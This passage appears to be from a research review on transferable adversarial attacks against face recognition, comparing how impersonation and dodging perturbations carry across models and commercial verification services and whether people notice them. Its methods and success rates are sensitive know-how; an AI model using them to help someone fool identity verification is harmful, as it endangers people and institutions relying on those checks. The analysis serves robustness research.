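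Using similar losses seems to have little effect on transfer between these models. CosFace's adversarial examples worked best on ArcFace, which has a similar loss, and succeeded there 2.7 times as often as on the softmax model. But the triplet model's examples also worked 2.3 times as often on ArcFace as on the softmax model, although the triplet loss has little in common with ArcFace's. Most of the difference in CosFace's success rates is therefore due to ArcFace being easy to fool.

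In the last comparison, all four networks learned from WebFace with the softmax loss, and only the architecture differed:

| Source | ResNet-50 | SENet-50 | MobileNet | Inception-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | – | 39.91% | 13.46% | 11.62% |
| SENet-50 | 52.13% | – | 18.49% | 15.32% |
| MobileNet | 12.92% | 12.76% | – | 4.19% |
| Inception-ResNet | 18.54% | 17.84% | 9.32% | – |

Transfer rates in the table clearly depend on how similar the models' architectures are. Attacks succeeded far more often between ResNet-50 and SENet-50, which use the same basic building block, than between any other pair. The lowest rate, 4.19%, is for attacks from MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, on Inception-ResNet, which is built quite differently.

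The ResNet-50 trained on WebFace with the softmax loss appears in all three comparisons, so its average rates show which kind of difference reduces transfer most:

| What differs between the two models | This network as source | This network as target |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 7.8% | 44.4% |
| Loss | 18.3% | 15.1% |
| Architecture | 21.7% | 27.9% |

Of the differences compared, a difference in training data reduces transfer the most when this network is the source but the least when it is the target. These comparisons are therefore not enough to show whether data or architecture generally matters more for transfer between face models.

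### Aiming at an embedding or at a label

These attacks all moved the altered photograph's embedding towards that of the target photograph. Zhong and Deng also tried attacking labels, as researchers do with object classifiers. They kept the classification layer that developers normally discard, let the source model assign the target photograph to one of its training identities, and pushed the altered photograph towards that identity.

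The label attack succeeded 31.92% of the time when transferred from the VGGFace2 model to the WebFace model, and the embedding attack succeeded 65.95% of the time. The embedding attack succeeded about two to eight times as often as the label attack in all twelve pairings of training data.

A likely reason is that the source model's labels poorly describe people outside its training set. Suppose the target person most resembles an actor in that set, according to the source model. The label attack then moves the altered photograph towards the actor. This helps only if the target model also places the target person near that actor, which it may not do if it was trained on photographs of other people. The embedding attack instead aims at the target person's own photograph, which every face model can embed. Zhong and Deng likewise suggest that the models' embedding spaces have more in common than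 their sets of labels do.

The number of steps also affected transfer. On object pictures, a single large step transferred better than ten plain small ones. On faces, the iterative embedding attack beat the single-step version in 10 of 12 pairings, for example by 65.95% to 23.60% from VGGFace2 to WebFace. This is evidence against a simple linear account of transfer between face models. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the object attacks only had to cause some error, while impersonation requires bringing the embedding close to a particular point, which one step may not do.

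### Averaging out what is peculiar to one model

Two models may have a lot in common even if the plain attack rarely transfers between them. The source model's gradient may contain a useful shared part that is hidden by a larger part specific to that model.

For example, suppose a model's gradient has a part of length 1 that it shares with other models and a perpendicular part of length 3 that is specific to that model. The cosine between the gradient and the shared direction is then 1/√10, or 0.32. Averaging the gradients of nine variants of the model whose specific parts are unrelated leaves the shared part at length 1 and shrinks the specific part by a factor of √9, also to length 1. The cosine rises to 1/√2, or 0.71, so a perturbation along the averaged gradient has more than twice the effect on other models for the same pixel budget.

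The variants can be separately trained models, or a single model with randomly chosen parts switched off. Randomly shifting, rotating and resizing the photograph has a similar effect, because each version gives a somewhat different gradient. Variants of one model share most of their weights, so the parts of their gradients specific to each variant don't cancel as completely as in the example.

Zhong and Deng tested both kinds of variation, together with momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier steps. The budget stayed at 10:

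| Source → target | Plain attack | Varied photograph | Varied photograph and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace → VGGFace2 | 7.29% | 74.05% | 84.52% |
| VGGFace2 → WebFace | 65.95% | 91.86% | 96.76% |
| ArcFace → triplet | 7.93% | 84.20% | 88.76% |
| Triplet → ArcFace | 61.32% | 96.67% | 98.34% |
| MobileNet → Inception-ResNet | 4.19% | 54.24% | 64.80% |
| SENet-50 → ResNet-50 | 52.13% | 99.02% | 99.53% |

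Many of the rates end up near 90%, although every column uses the same trained models. Zhong and Deng also tracked the distance between the altered photograph and the target photograph during the computation. Compared with the plain attack, the attack with variation ended with a larger distance on the source model and smaller distances on three target models. The plain attack had evidently used part of its perturbation budget on changes that affect only the source model.

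This affects the explanation of the asymmetries, because a better calculation on the WebFace model could hardly have raised the rate from 7% to 85% if that model lacked most of the features the VGGFace2 model uses. The WebFace model must already have responded to enough of the same pixel patterns, but the plain attack failed to find them. The toy model's broad and narrow feature sets may still explain some of the remaining difference between 85% and 97%.

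The results also count against the idea that attacks on face models mostly exploit model-specific flaws. For most pairs, some perturbation within the budget works on two networks trained on photographs of different people. But the results don't show why the networks respond alike. Features that help predict identity would explain it, but so would a weakness common to convolutional networks, since all of these models are convolutional.

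### RobFR's fifteen models

Yang and colleagues used each of their 15 normally trained models to create attacks on the other 14. They changed each pixel value by at most 8 steps and tested both dodging and impersonation. Attacks transferred well between models from the same architecture family, and impersonation was harder than dodging. The general pattern was the same on four sets of test faces, including one with many profile views.

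Yang and colleagues also found that AM-Softmax, CosFace and ArcFace models transferred well to one another, which they attributed to the models' similar losses (AM-Softmax and CosFace have the same formula). But most of these models also have the same 50-layer architecture, and in Zhong and Deng's results, margin-loss models seem to be easy targets for other sources too. Similar losses may contribute less than Yang and colleagues suppose.

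The white-box measurements help explain why transfer is possible even when two models' gradients agree only slightly. For impersonation, an attacker with full access needed a median change of only 0.8 to 1.4 steps per pixel value, depending on the model. With a budget of 8 steps, a perturbation computed on another model can be several times less efficient and still succeed.

Yang and colleagues report that light networks such as MobileNet and ShuffleNet are easily fooled by attacks from other models. White-box attacks also needed some of the smallest changes to fool these networks, so they seem to be more sensitive in general. In Zhong and Deng's comparison, however, MobileNet was harder to fool than ResNet-50 or SENet-50, and the attack from Inception-ResNet succeeded on it only half as often as on the other two. The two studies used different losses and thresholds, and Zhong and Deng's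 stricter threshold makes impersonation harder, so a light network is not necessarily an easy target for impersonation.

### Is a triplet model a good source or a bad one?

The two studies appear to contradict each other about the triplet loss. Zhong and Deng found that adversarial examples transferred best from their triplet model. Yang and colleagues found that transfer was worst from FaceNet, which they list as a triplet model, and they suggest that its different loss and architecture limit transfer.

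FaceNet uses an Inception-ResNet, while Zhong and Deng's triplet model is a ResNet-50. Their comparison of architectures includes an Inception-ResNet trained with the softmax loss, which makes a rough test possible. Compared with a ResNet-50 or SENet-50 source attacking the same target, the Inception-ResNet succeeded between 0.36 and 0.69 times as often:

- **On ResNet-50:** 18.54%, against 52.13% from SENet-50.
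- **On SENet-50:** 17.84%, against 39.91% from ResNet-50.
- **On MobileNet:** 9.32%, against 13.46% from ResNet-50.

With the strongest version of the attack, it was the weakest source for all three of these targets, so the architecture makes a source worse.

However, attacks on CosFace and ArcFace targets succeeded 2.5 to 2.8 times as often when the source ResNet-50 was trained with the triplet loss instead of the softmax loss. If the effects of architecture and loss multiply, an Inception-ResNet trained with the triplet loss should be 0.9 to 1.9 times as good a source as a residual network trained with the softmax loss, which would make FaceNet an average or fairly good source.

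The architecture therefore explains part of the conflict but probably not all of it. The multiplication is only a guess, because nobody in these studies trained an Inception-ResNet and a ResNet-50 with both losses on the same photographs. Yang and colleagues also downloaded FaceNet instead of training it, so they didn't control its training data or other details of its training. FaceNet's poor results don't show that training with a triplet loss makes a model a bad source of transferable adversarial examples.

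### Does it help more to know the architecture or the data?

In *FACESEC*, Tong, Chen and colleagues attacked five face recognition networks, each of which classified photographs of 100 known people, and varied what the attacker knew. An attacker who didn't know the target's architecture used a combination of the four other architectures. An attacker who didn't know the target's training photographs used other photographs of the same 100 people.

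The average success rates for dodging over the five networks were as follows. The small pixel changes had a budget of 8 steps, while the patterns on glasses frames and stickers could be as strong as the attacker liked:

| What the attacker knows | Small pixel changes | Glasses frames | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76% | 11% | 2% |
| Training photographs | 79% | 13% | 3% |
| Architecture | 91% | 55% | 40% |
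| Both | 98% | 99% | 97% |

Tong and colleagues conclude that knowing the architecture is much more useful than knowing the training data. The difference is large for glasses and stickers but modest for small pixel changes. With these pixel changes, knowing only the architecture was slightly worse than knowing neither for one of the five networks, a 50-layer ArcFace model (81% against 87%).

The experiment's design also inflates the benefit of knowing the architecture. Tong and colleagues started each of the five networks from a published face model with the same architecture, then trained it further on the 100 people. An attacker who knew the architecture could therefore start from the same published weights as the target, which already reflected the original training data. Knowing the training photographs added little, since the attacker already had other pictures of the same people. The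 experiment mainly shows that sharing a pretrained network helps an attacker, and it doesn't show how much sharing the architecture alone would help.

Tong and colleagues also attacked two of the published models on verification of people outside the training sets. When the attacker knew nothing about the target, small pixel changes succeeded on 26% of the photographs for VGGFace and 55% for FaceNet. They conclude that open-set systems like these are more vulnerable than systems with a fixed list of people. Their figures support this for glasses, stickers and face masks but not for small pixel changes, which succeeded more often on the corresponding fixed-list systems (40% and 83%).

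### Newer attacks on ordinarily trained models

Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, repeated the plain attack with four face models that have since become common in this research. IR152 is a 152-layer residual network, IRSE50 is a close relative of SENet-50, and MobileFace is a light network. The fourth is FaceNet. The budget was again 10 and the false accept rate one in a thousand. Each cell gives the rate for the plain attack, followed by the rate for the method that Zhou and colleagues developed:

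| Source | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet | MobileFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | – | 29.0% → 99.4% | 9.3% → 90.3% | 5.6% → 96.4% |
| IRSE50 | 32.3% → 74.4% | – | 15.5% → 89.8% | 79.1% → 98.3% |
| FaceNet | 7.8% → 42.6% | 12.5% → 65.0% | – | 5.4% → 56.9% |
| MobileFace | 5.3% → 67.7% | 73.4% → 98.2% | 7.5% → 90.8% | – |

Half of the plain rates are below 10%. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) also reports low transfer between face models, both for its own attack and for a classical iterative one. The attacks between IRSE50 and MobileFace are the two exceptions in the table. They succeeded more than 70% of the time in both directions, even though one network is much smaller than the other. The two networks may share training data or some other part of their training.

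Zhou and colleagues varied the source network by training additional copies of it, some from its published weights and some from random weights. They computed each perturbation on the copies at many stages of training at once. With MobileFace as the source, this raised the success rate on IR152 from 5.3% to 35.9% and on FaceNet from 7.5% to 67.9%. When they also disturbed the copies' internal activations to make the copies harder to fool, the rates rose to 67.7% and 90.8%.

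Part of the gain may come from new information rather than averaging, because the copies were trained on an additional set of faces. Success also depends on how thoroughly the attacker carries out the calculation. Zhou and colleagues tested Zhong and Deng's method of switching off parts of the source model, using far fewer steps than the original study, and the transfer rate from MobileFace to IR152 rose only from 5.3% to 7.0%.

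FaceNet remained the weakest source under the new method but became an easy target, with attacks computed on each of the other three models succeeding against it about 90% of the time. This asymmetry is larger than most of those that remained in Zhong and Deng's results after averaging. Attacks computed on FaceNet still have trouble exploiting whatever it shares with the other models.

Several attacks published in 2026 use the same four models. *Adv-TGD* (2026), which makes natural-looking changes with an image generator, computes each attack on three of them and tests it on the fourth. It also reports that the unaltered photographs already passed as the target person between 0.8% and 13.6% of the time, depending on the model and the set of photographs. Low transfer rates are hard to interpret without such a baseline, unless the researchers first remove pairs that the target model already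 accepts. *DiffAttack* (2026) sets its thresholds at a false accept rate of one in a hundred, ten times as lenient as in the studies above, so its success rates are not comparable with theirs.

Dodging can come close to complete transfer. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) describes an attack that alters photographs so that face-swapping software can't extract the person's identity. Changes computed on ArcFace lowered the cosine similarity between the original and altered photographs by about 0.98 on CosFace, SphereFace and ElasticFace as well. Since a photograph's similarity to itself is 1, this left the similarity near 0, as it would be for photographs of two strangers. Dodging only requires the embedding to move far from the original, so it can move in a different direction on each model.

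### Face models built on vision transformers

There is less evidence about vision transformers, although some of the most accurate face models now use them. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) tested visible patterns worn on the face and found that vision transformers resisted them much better than convolutional face models, though the patterns still transferred across all the models tested. These patterns differ greatly from the small pixel changes discussed so far, so the transformers' advantage may be larger or smaller against those changes.

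This fits the ImageNet benchmark of Wang, Ge and colleagues, in which attacks computed on a convolutional network also transferred less well to vision transformers. But attacks may transfer easily between two vision transformers. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found success rates of 91% to 93% on medical images for every pairing of vision transformers, compared with 72% to 74% for attacks from another convolutional network on a ResNet-50. If the same holds for faces, a vision transformer will protect a system mainly against attackers who don't have one of their own.

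Visible changes to a face can also transfer well. *StyleAT* (2026) tested semantic edits, which change a person's appearance in natural-looking ways, on seven face networks. It divided the success rate on other models by the success rate on the source model, so a score of 1 means perfect transfer. One kind of edit scored 0.76 on LFW and 0.86 on a second set of faces, and another scored 0.43 and 0.68. Face models evidently respond similarly to visible changes as well as to invisible ones, so a high transfer rate alone doesn't show that an attack works through non-robust features.

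## What the perturbations change for face models and for people

High transfer rates don't show whether the pixel changes that fool several face models involve patterns that help predict identity, or whether people can see the changes. Researchers have tested both questions mostly on pictures of objects.

### A relabelling experiment for faces

The most direct test would be to repeat Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment with people's identities in place of object classes. A brief literature search found no study that does this, though one may exist.

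The fixed-label set, which gave the best evidence for objects, would not work for verification. Suppose researchers move every photograph of Anna slightly towards Ben and label it "Ben", then move every photograph of Ben slightly towards Carla and label it "Carla". With objects, a network that learns only the visible content gives normal pictures the wrong names, but verification doesn't use names. All the photographs labelled "Ben" still show Anna, so a face model could learn to group photographs by person from the visible faces alone. It would then verify strangers well without learning anything from the perturbations.

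Each photograph therefore needs its own randomly chosen target:

1. Train an ordinary face model, for example a ResNet-50 with the ArcFace loss on WebFace, which has 10,575 people.
2. For each training photograph, draw another person at random. Move the photograph's embedding towards that person's centre without changing any pixel value by more than 8 steps, and give the photograph that person's label.
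3. Train a new network on the altered photographs and their new labels in the ordinary way.
4. Test it on unaltered pairs of photographs of people who were not in the training set.

Each label would then cover about 46 photographs, nearly all of different people, and they would have little in common except the perturbations. If the new network verified strangers well, the perturbations would have to contain patterns that help tell people apart in general.

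A fairer baseline than 50%, the score for guessing, would be the score of a second network trained on the same labels but with random noise instead of perturbations. Any network tends to give similar embeddings to similar pictures, and two photographs of one person are on average more alike than photographs of two different people.

Random labels also allow the leakage that Goh described, in which a network learns from faint traces of robust features. Researchers could estimate the size of this leakage by training a third network on perturbations computed on an adversarially trained face model. If a network trained on the ordinary model's perturbations learned clearly more than this third network, leakage could not be the whole explanation.

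The new network might also recognise normal photographs of people in the training set but fail on strangers. In that case, the perturbations would contain features specific to those people or that photo collection, rather than features useful for verification. Repeating the third step with several architectures would show whether the source model's adversarial examples most often fool the networks that learn most from the perturbations.

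### Different regions of the face

The evidence on faces is less direct. Yang and colleagues compared attention maps, which show the image regions that most influence a network's output. They found that leading face models have different maps for the same photograph, whereas object classifiers generally have similar ones. They concluded that an attack concentrates on the regions that most influence the source model and so transfers poorly to models that depend on other regions.

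Li and Shao (2025), in *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples*, reached a similar conclusion from the gradients in the networks' middle layers. They argue that both the decisive and the supporting facial features are specific to each model. They cite a psychological study which found that people depend most on the forehead, followed by the eyes, mouth, chin and nose. Both papers present the maps as illustrations and compare them by eye, without measuring their overlap.

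Two face models can share features even if they weigh regions of the face differently. Suppose model A's gradient is three times as strong around the eyes as around the mouth, and model B's is three times as strong around the mouth as around the eyes. Their attention maps would look like opposites. But if both models respond to the same patterns within each region, the cosine between their gradients is (3 × 1 + 1 × 3)/10 = 0.6, which is high enough for an attack to transfer well. Two other models could have identical maps but respond to unrelated patterns around the eyes, and the cosine between their gradients would be close to 0.

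The usual attacks on face models make it matter even less which regions a model relies on, because they use only the sign of each gradient value. A perturbation computed on model A changes the mouth by as many steps per pixel as the eyes, even if A hardly depends on the mouth. If the signs are also right for model B, the attack is just as strong on B when B relies on different regions. The signs are probably less reliable for B where A's gradient is weak.

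An attention map shows which parts of an image a network is sensitive to, but not which features in those parts it responds to. The map is also coarse. In many face networks, the last convolutional layer divides a 112 × 112 pixel crop into a 7 × 7 grid, so a map made from that layer has one value for each block of 16 × 16 pixels. A pattern that reverses from one pixel to the next does not appear in such a map.

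As Li and Shao added a perturbation step by step, a single ResNet-50's map moved from one part of the face to another, and so did a MobileNet's. If small pixel changes can move one model's map this much, a difference between two models' maps on one photograph is weak evidence that the models consistently use different features.

Attacks that target more of the face offer a rough test of how much the regions matter. Yang and colleagues' attack covers four small squares around randomly chosen facial landmarks at each step, so that the gradient has to come from the rest of the face. Li and Shao add up the shifting maps of the source model and attack all the features that these maps mark as important. Li and Shao compared both with a plain momentum attack and reported these success rates for impersonation:

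| Source → target | Momentum attack | Covered landmarks | Combined maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet → ArcFace | 23.9% | 25.2% | 31.9% |
| ArcFace → FaceNet | 29.9% | 31.8% | 34.6% |
| CosFace → ArcFace | 49.7% | 50.5% | 55.5% |
| SphereFace → CosFace | 81.0% | 82.8% | 83.6% |

Across all twelve pairings of these four models, covering landmarks added 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points and combining maps added 2.6 to 8.0. Randomly varying the photograph, without regard to facial regions, added 1.9 to 6.2. The gain from combining maps may come partly from attacking a middle layer instead of the final embedding. Differences between regions therefore seem to explain only a modest part of why attacks fail to transfer, unless covering landmarks and combining maps are poor ways to overcome those differences.

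Embedding distances are better evidence of what models have in common. Zhong and Deng tracked them during their strongest attack. By the end, the average distance to the target photograph was almost as small in three target models, each trained on a different dataset, as in the source model. The same pixel changes had moved the photographs towards the same people in all four separately trained embedding spaces.

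The distances are more informative than a success rate, which measures only whether a photograph crossed the threshold. But all four models were ResNet-50 networks trained with the softmax loss, so their common architecture could partly explain the result. The distances also don't show that the changed patterns predict identity in normal photographs, which the relabelling experiment would test.

### Do people notice the change?

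The statement that people do not see these patterns can mean that they cannot tell a photograph has changed, that they notice a change but still see the same person, or that the change gives them no information about the person the attacker is trying to resemble. The second can be true without the other two. Someone could notice some grain in a photograph of Anna and still recognise her, yet be slightly more inclined than before to say that she looks like Ben.

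A pixel budget limits the numerical size of a change but doesn't guarantee that people won't notice it, because visibility also depends on the change's pattern and the image underneath. Zhong and Deng call their changes of up to 10 steps in pixel value imperceptible, and Yang and colleagues write that researchers usually assume people cannot distinguish adversarial examples from the originals. Neither paper reports testing this on people.

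In *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021) tested whether people could tell that photographs had been altered. They ran dodging attacks on an Inception-ResNet trained on VGGFace2, using photographs from LFW and, for most attacks, up to 10,000 queries per pair. Online workers first saw an unaltered face and a heavily altered one. Each worker then judged ten photographs, one at a time, as altered or unaltered, or said they could not tell. Eleven workers judged each photograph, and the majority answer counted.

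The table gives some of the results. The budget ε here apparently limits the ℓ2 norm, so the values are not comparable with the per-pixel budgets of other face papers. NES, Bandits and Square are three ways of searching for a perturbation by querying the model:

| Attack | ε | Average size of the change | Success against the model | Photographs people judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 12 | 4.7 | 85.2% | 47% |
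| NES | 20 | 5.9 | 99.8% | 60% |
| NES | 50 | 9.1 | 100% | 82% |
| Bandits | 20 | 6.7 | 99.8% | 54% |
| Square | 14 | 10.0 | 93.0% | 60% |
| Square | 20 | 15.0 | 99.8% | 97% |

Guessing would give about 50%, or somewhat less if workers often chose "could not tell". Each percentage comes from 100 photographs and has a standard error of about five points, so the 54% for Bandits is not reliably better than guessing. Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues conclude that no attack both fooled the model every time and escaped detection, but Bandits came very close.

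The size of a change predicted its visibility poorly. The NES changes at ε = 50 were smaller on average than the Square changes at ε = 14, but people judged 82% of the NES photographs correctly and only 60% of the Square ones. Changes seemed easiest to spot on brightly lit faces with a lot of visible skin.

The workers knew that some photographs were altered and had seen an exaggerated example, so they probably noticed more than someone scrolling through a website would. They would probably have noticed even more with the original photograph alongside. Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues did not ask whether the altered photograph still looked like the same person.

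Other surveys on faces asked different questions. *Face-Off* (2020), which describes a tool that hides people from face recognition, asked 167 workers to rate altered portraits and 163 to rate photographs with a face in the background. They rated how useful the pictures still were rather than whether the pictures had been altered. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) asked 40 people to compare several kinds of attack, including how obvious the changes looked. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* asked participants to rate the visible flaws in 25 original and 75 altered photographs from 1 to 5.

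*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey that tested whether people can detect changes of 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps per pixel value in photographs of birds. The participants first saw a picture changed by 8 steps as an example of a highly perturbed image. Face papers, however, often use a budget of 8 or 10 steps and describe the result as invisible.

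### Do people see something different?

No study found for this report tests whether small pixel changes make people mistake one person for another. The best evidence comes from research on object recognition. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people pictures for about 63 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers computed the perturbations on ten networks at once, after adding a layer to each network that imitates the blur of the human eye. At ε = 32, the changes were visible, but people with unlimited time generally still named the right class.

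A visible perturbation could cause errors simply by making a picture less clear. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it. This keeps its size and texture but breaks the match with the picture, and it changed the answers of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. The table shows how many people did worse on the normal perturbations:

| Pictures | People tested | Worse than on originals | Worse than with flipped perturbations |
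|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

In another part of the experiment, both answer choices were wrong. For example, people might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the class the perturbation targeted more than half the time in all three groups of pictures, so the perturbations gave them some information about that class.

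In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit and used much smaller changes. In their most convincing experiment, 389 people saw two versions of one photograph side by side, for example an omelette perturbed towards "cat" and the same omelette perturbed towards "truck". In some blocks of trials they chose the version that looked more like a cat, and in others the one that looked more like a truck. Someone who just preferred the clearer picture would choose the same version in both kinds of block and show no overall preference for the attacker's class.

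At ε = 2, people chose the version that the perturbation favoured 52% of the time, while a network that was not used to compute the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. Averaged over budgets from 2 to 16, people's preference was about five to seven percentage points above chance, and it grew with the budget. So people can get some information from these perturbations at budgets typical of face research, at least about objects. The effect on people is far smaller than on networks, and it appeared only because the visible content of the omelette favoured neither answer.

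Veerabadran and colleagues also compared perturbations from a convolutional network with those from a network based on self-attention, as in vision transformers. People shown one of each side by side more often judged the self-attention version to be closer to the attacker's class. The self-attention perturbations also tended to follow the edges of objects. Perturbations computed on newer transformer-based face models may therefore be somewhat more meaningful to people, although this study did not test identity.

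In most of the eight experiments in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019), people guessed which label a network had given to a picture. For abstract patterns, they chose the network's label over a random one 74% of the time. With 48 labels to choose from, 88% of participants did better than chance.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, pointed out that this last figure makes the agreement sound much stronger than it was. A participant needed only two matches in 48 pictures to count as better than chance, and about 45% of blindfolded participants would have done so by the same method. On average, people chose the network's label for only 10% of the pictures, compared with 2% for guessing. When Dujmović and colleagues offered four labels that all fitted the colours and shapes in a pattern, agreement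 was only 28.5%, compared with 25% for guessing.

Most of these pictures had visible patterns, and many did not start from a photograph. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could decipher faint changes spread over a whole picture, and suggested that the limits of the eye might be why. Their results are therefore weak evidence about small changes to faces, for which the experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues are a better guide.

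Veerabadran and colleagues mention one study with faces, by Yuan and colleagues (2020). It used a network trained to match the responses of face-selective neurons in macaques, and altered pictures towards a target category, for example by shifting a human face towards a monkey's. Both people and monkeys responded as the network predicted. But the changes were easy to see, and telling a human from a monkey is a much coarser judgement than telling two people apart.

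The omelette experiment would be easy to adapt to identity. Participants could see two versions of a photograph of Anna, one perturbed towards Ben and one towards Carla, next to normal photographs of Ben and Carla. On some trials they would say which version looks more like Ben, and on others which looks more like Carla.

### What adversarially trained networks represent

If ordinary networks depend partly on patterns that hardly affect people, adversarially trained networks should depend more on patterns that people see. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), by the team behind the relabelling experiment, tested this by rebuilding pictures from a network's activations, as the team had done for the robust training set.

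Pictures rebuilt from an adversarially trained network's representations looked much like the originals, while those rebuilt from an ordinary network's did not. An ordinary network can thus represent two pictures almost identically even when they look quite different to people, as happens in impersonation. Raising a single activation in the adversarially trained network also tended to produce a pattern people could recognise.

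These networks recognised objects, but an adversarially trained face model might likewise depend more on visible features. Those features need not belong to the person's face. A hairstyle, a pair of glasses or studio lighting can remain visible after small pixel changes and still be poor evidence of who someone is.

### Patterns of the person and patterns of the photograph

Patterns that people can't see also need to be classified. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Buckner (2020) argues that a pattern in a picture can be signal, noise or an artefact. An artefact helps with prediction but is not a property of the thing being studied. For example, a lens flare reliably indicates where the light in a scene comes from, but its shape also depends on the lens.

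Buckner allows that patterns people can't see may be real. For example, many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see real contrasts in plumage that are invisible to most people. However, he uses "non-robust" to mean incomprehensible to humans, but under Ilyas and colleagues' definition a visible detail can also be non-robust.

Buckner's argument does not depend on that point, and it applies well to faces, although he does not use this example. Suppose a face model relies on a fine pattern that people overlook. The pattern might come from the person, such as skin texture, or from the camera, the file compression or the way someone assembled the collection. In either case, it could help predict which photographs show the same person, and an attacker could reverse it.

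Testing on people the model has never seen does not fully separate these possibilities. LFW consists of news photographs, and two pictures of the same person sometimes come from the same event. If one photographer took both, traces of the camera would help the model match them correctly. A better test would include photographs of one person from different cameras and photographs of different people from the same camera. Camera traces should mislead the model on these pairs, while a pattern that belongs to the person should still help.

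Buckner proposes three ways to identify artefacts. One is to find out how they arise, as engineers did when they traced the checkerboard patterns in generated images to a particular step in the network. Another is to see whether a feature appears under many different methods. Zhong and Deng's results partly meet this test, because their attacks transferred between models trained on four collections. But all four collections consist mainly of celebrity photographs, so they could share some photographers and kinds of image processing. The networks were also all convolutional.

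The third way is to change the supposed cause and measure how far the embeddings move. Researchers could photograph the same people with two cameras on the same day, or process one set of photographs in several ways. A pattern that disappears when only the camera changes is not a property of the face.

A perturbation can transfer whether the models share a pattern from the skin or one from the camera, so the distinction hardly matters to an attacker. It does matter to a developer who wants to make a model robust. Removing a camera pattern may lower the model's benchmark score but should do little harm at a border gate, where every traveller stands in front of the same camera. Removing a fine but genuine detail of the face would make the model worse at telling people apart.

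## Tests on commercial services and complete systems

In transfer tests on research models, researchers usually gave the source and target models the same finished crop, so the tests left out the cropping that a complete system does. The researchers also knew the target's architecture and training data, which companies that sell face verification online keep secret. Customers of these companies upload two whole photographs and get back a similarity score.

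### One set of altered photographs, four services

Zhong and Deng tested four such services in 2020. Using private face models, they altered 4,069 LFW photographs, chosen to cover as many of the 6,000 standard pairs as possible. They used dodging for same-person pairs and impersonation for different-person pairs, and sent each pair to each service only once, without using the scores. They called the altered collection TALFW. It gave these accuracies:

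| Service or model | Original LFW | TALFW |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.47% | 69.28% |
| Microsoft | 98.12% | 70.93% |
| Baidu | 97.72% | 72.07% |
| Face++ | 96.95% | 73.90% |
| All four services combined | 99.65% | 72.33% |
| VGGFace2 model | 99.43% | 71.47% |
| ArcFace, ResNet-100 | 99.82% | 63.45% |
| ArcFace, MobileNet | 99.35% | 50.77% |

A score near 50% is about the worst possible under the LFW protocol, which fits the threshold to the pairs being tested, because a threshold that accepts every pair is right half the time. Accuracy could fall further if the threshold were fixed in advance on normal photographs.

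The services received whole pictures and detected and cropped the faces themselves, so the perturbations worked despite four unknown kinds of preprocessing. The services did somewhat better than most of the open models, but their networks may not be more robust. An ArcFace ResNet-50 scored 54.15% on TALFW, and strong JPEG compression was enough to raise this to 73.93%, about the level of the services. Blurring the pictures raised it to 77.95%, and an adversarially trained model reached 82.17%.

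Combining the four services produced fewer errors than the best single service on the original photographs, but more errors than Face++ alone on TALFW. If four services that are each right about 71.5% of the time made independent errors, a majority vote (with ties decided at random) would be right about 80% of the time. The combination's actual accuracy on TALFW was 72.33%, which suggests that the services mostly failed on the same pairs. Some of these shared errors may come from pairs that any model would easily confuse. The rest suggest that the four networks respond to many of the same pixel patterns, whether because those patterns predict identity or because the companies use similar architectures and training photographs. In either case, adding another company's service gives little protection against this attack.

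*Perturbation Inactivation Based Adversarial Defense for Face Recognition* (2022) gives further results for the same photographs and services. At a threshold that let through 0.1% of the different-person pairs, the services accepted between 2.5% and 5.4% of the same-person pairs. The paper also tested a filter that rebuilds each photograph from a selected set of image patterns before it reaches a service. With the filter, accuracy at the threshold where both kinds of error are equally common rose from 68–72% to 89–94%, so much of the perturbation was removable. The filter can also increase errors on unaltered photographs. On frontal and profile photographs from another collection, it raised ArcFace's error rate from 3.29% to 20.28%.

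### Impersonation at stricter thresholds

Zhong and Deng also tested impersonation separately on Face++, which returns its own thresholds for three false accept rates with every score. They computed each attack on three ResNet-50 networks at once, trained on the same photographs with the softmax, CosFace and ArcFace losses:

| Training data of the source models | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
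|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace | 83.80% | 69.80% | 56.70% |
| VGGFace2 | 88.30% | 80.50% | 71.29% |
| MS-Celeb-1M | 88.40% | 81.69% | 73.70% |

Making the threshold a hundred times stricter lowered the best attack's success by only about 15 percentage points, but lowered that of the attack from the WebFace models by 27, so a good source model matters more when the threshold is strict. This test did not cover false match rates of one in a million or lower, where deployed systems often work. If the next tenfold tightening reduced the best attack's success by about as much as the last one did, roughly two thirds of its attempts would still succeed.

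Yang and colleagues tested Microsoft's and Tencent's services with perturbations that were computed on ArcFace, CosFace, FaceNet and SphereFace and changed each pixel value by at most 8 steps. Microsoft's service was right on 98.8% of unaltered LFW pairs and Tencent's on 99.5%, but they concluded that neither was acceptably robust. As in their other tests, the thresholds were probably more lenient than a bank's would be.

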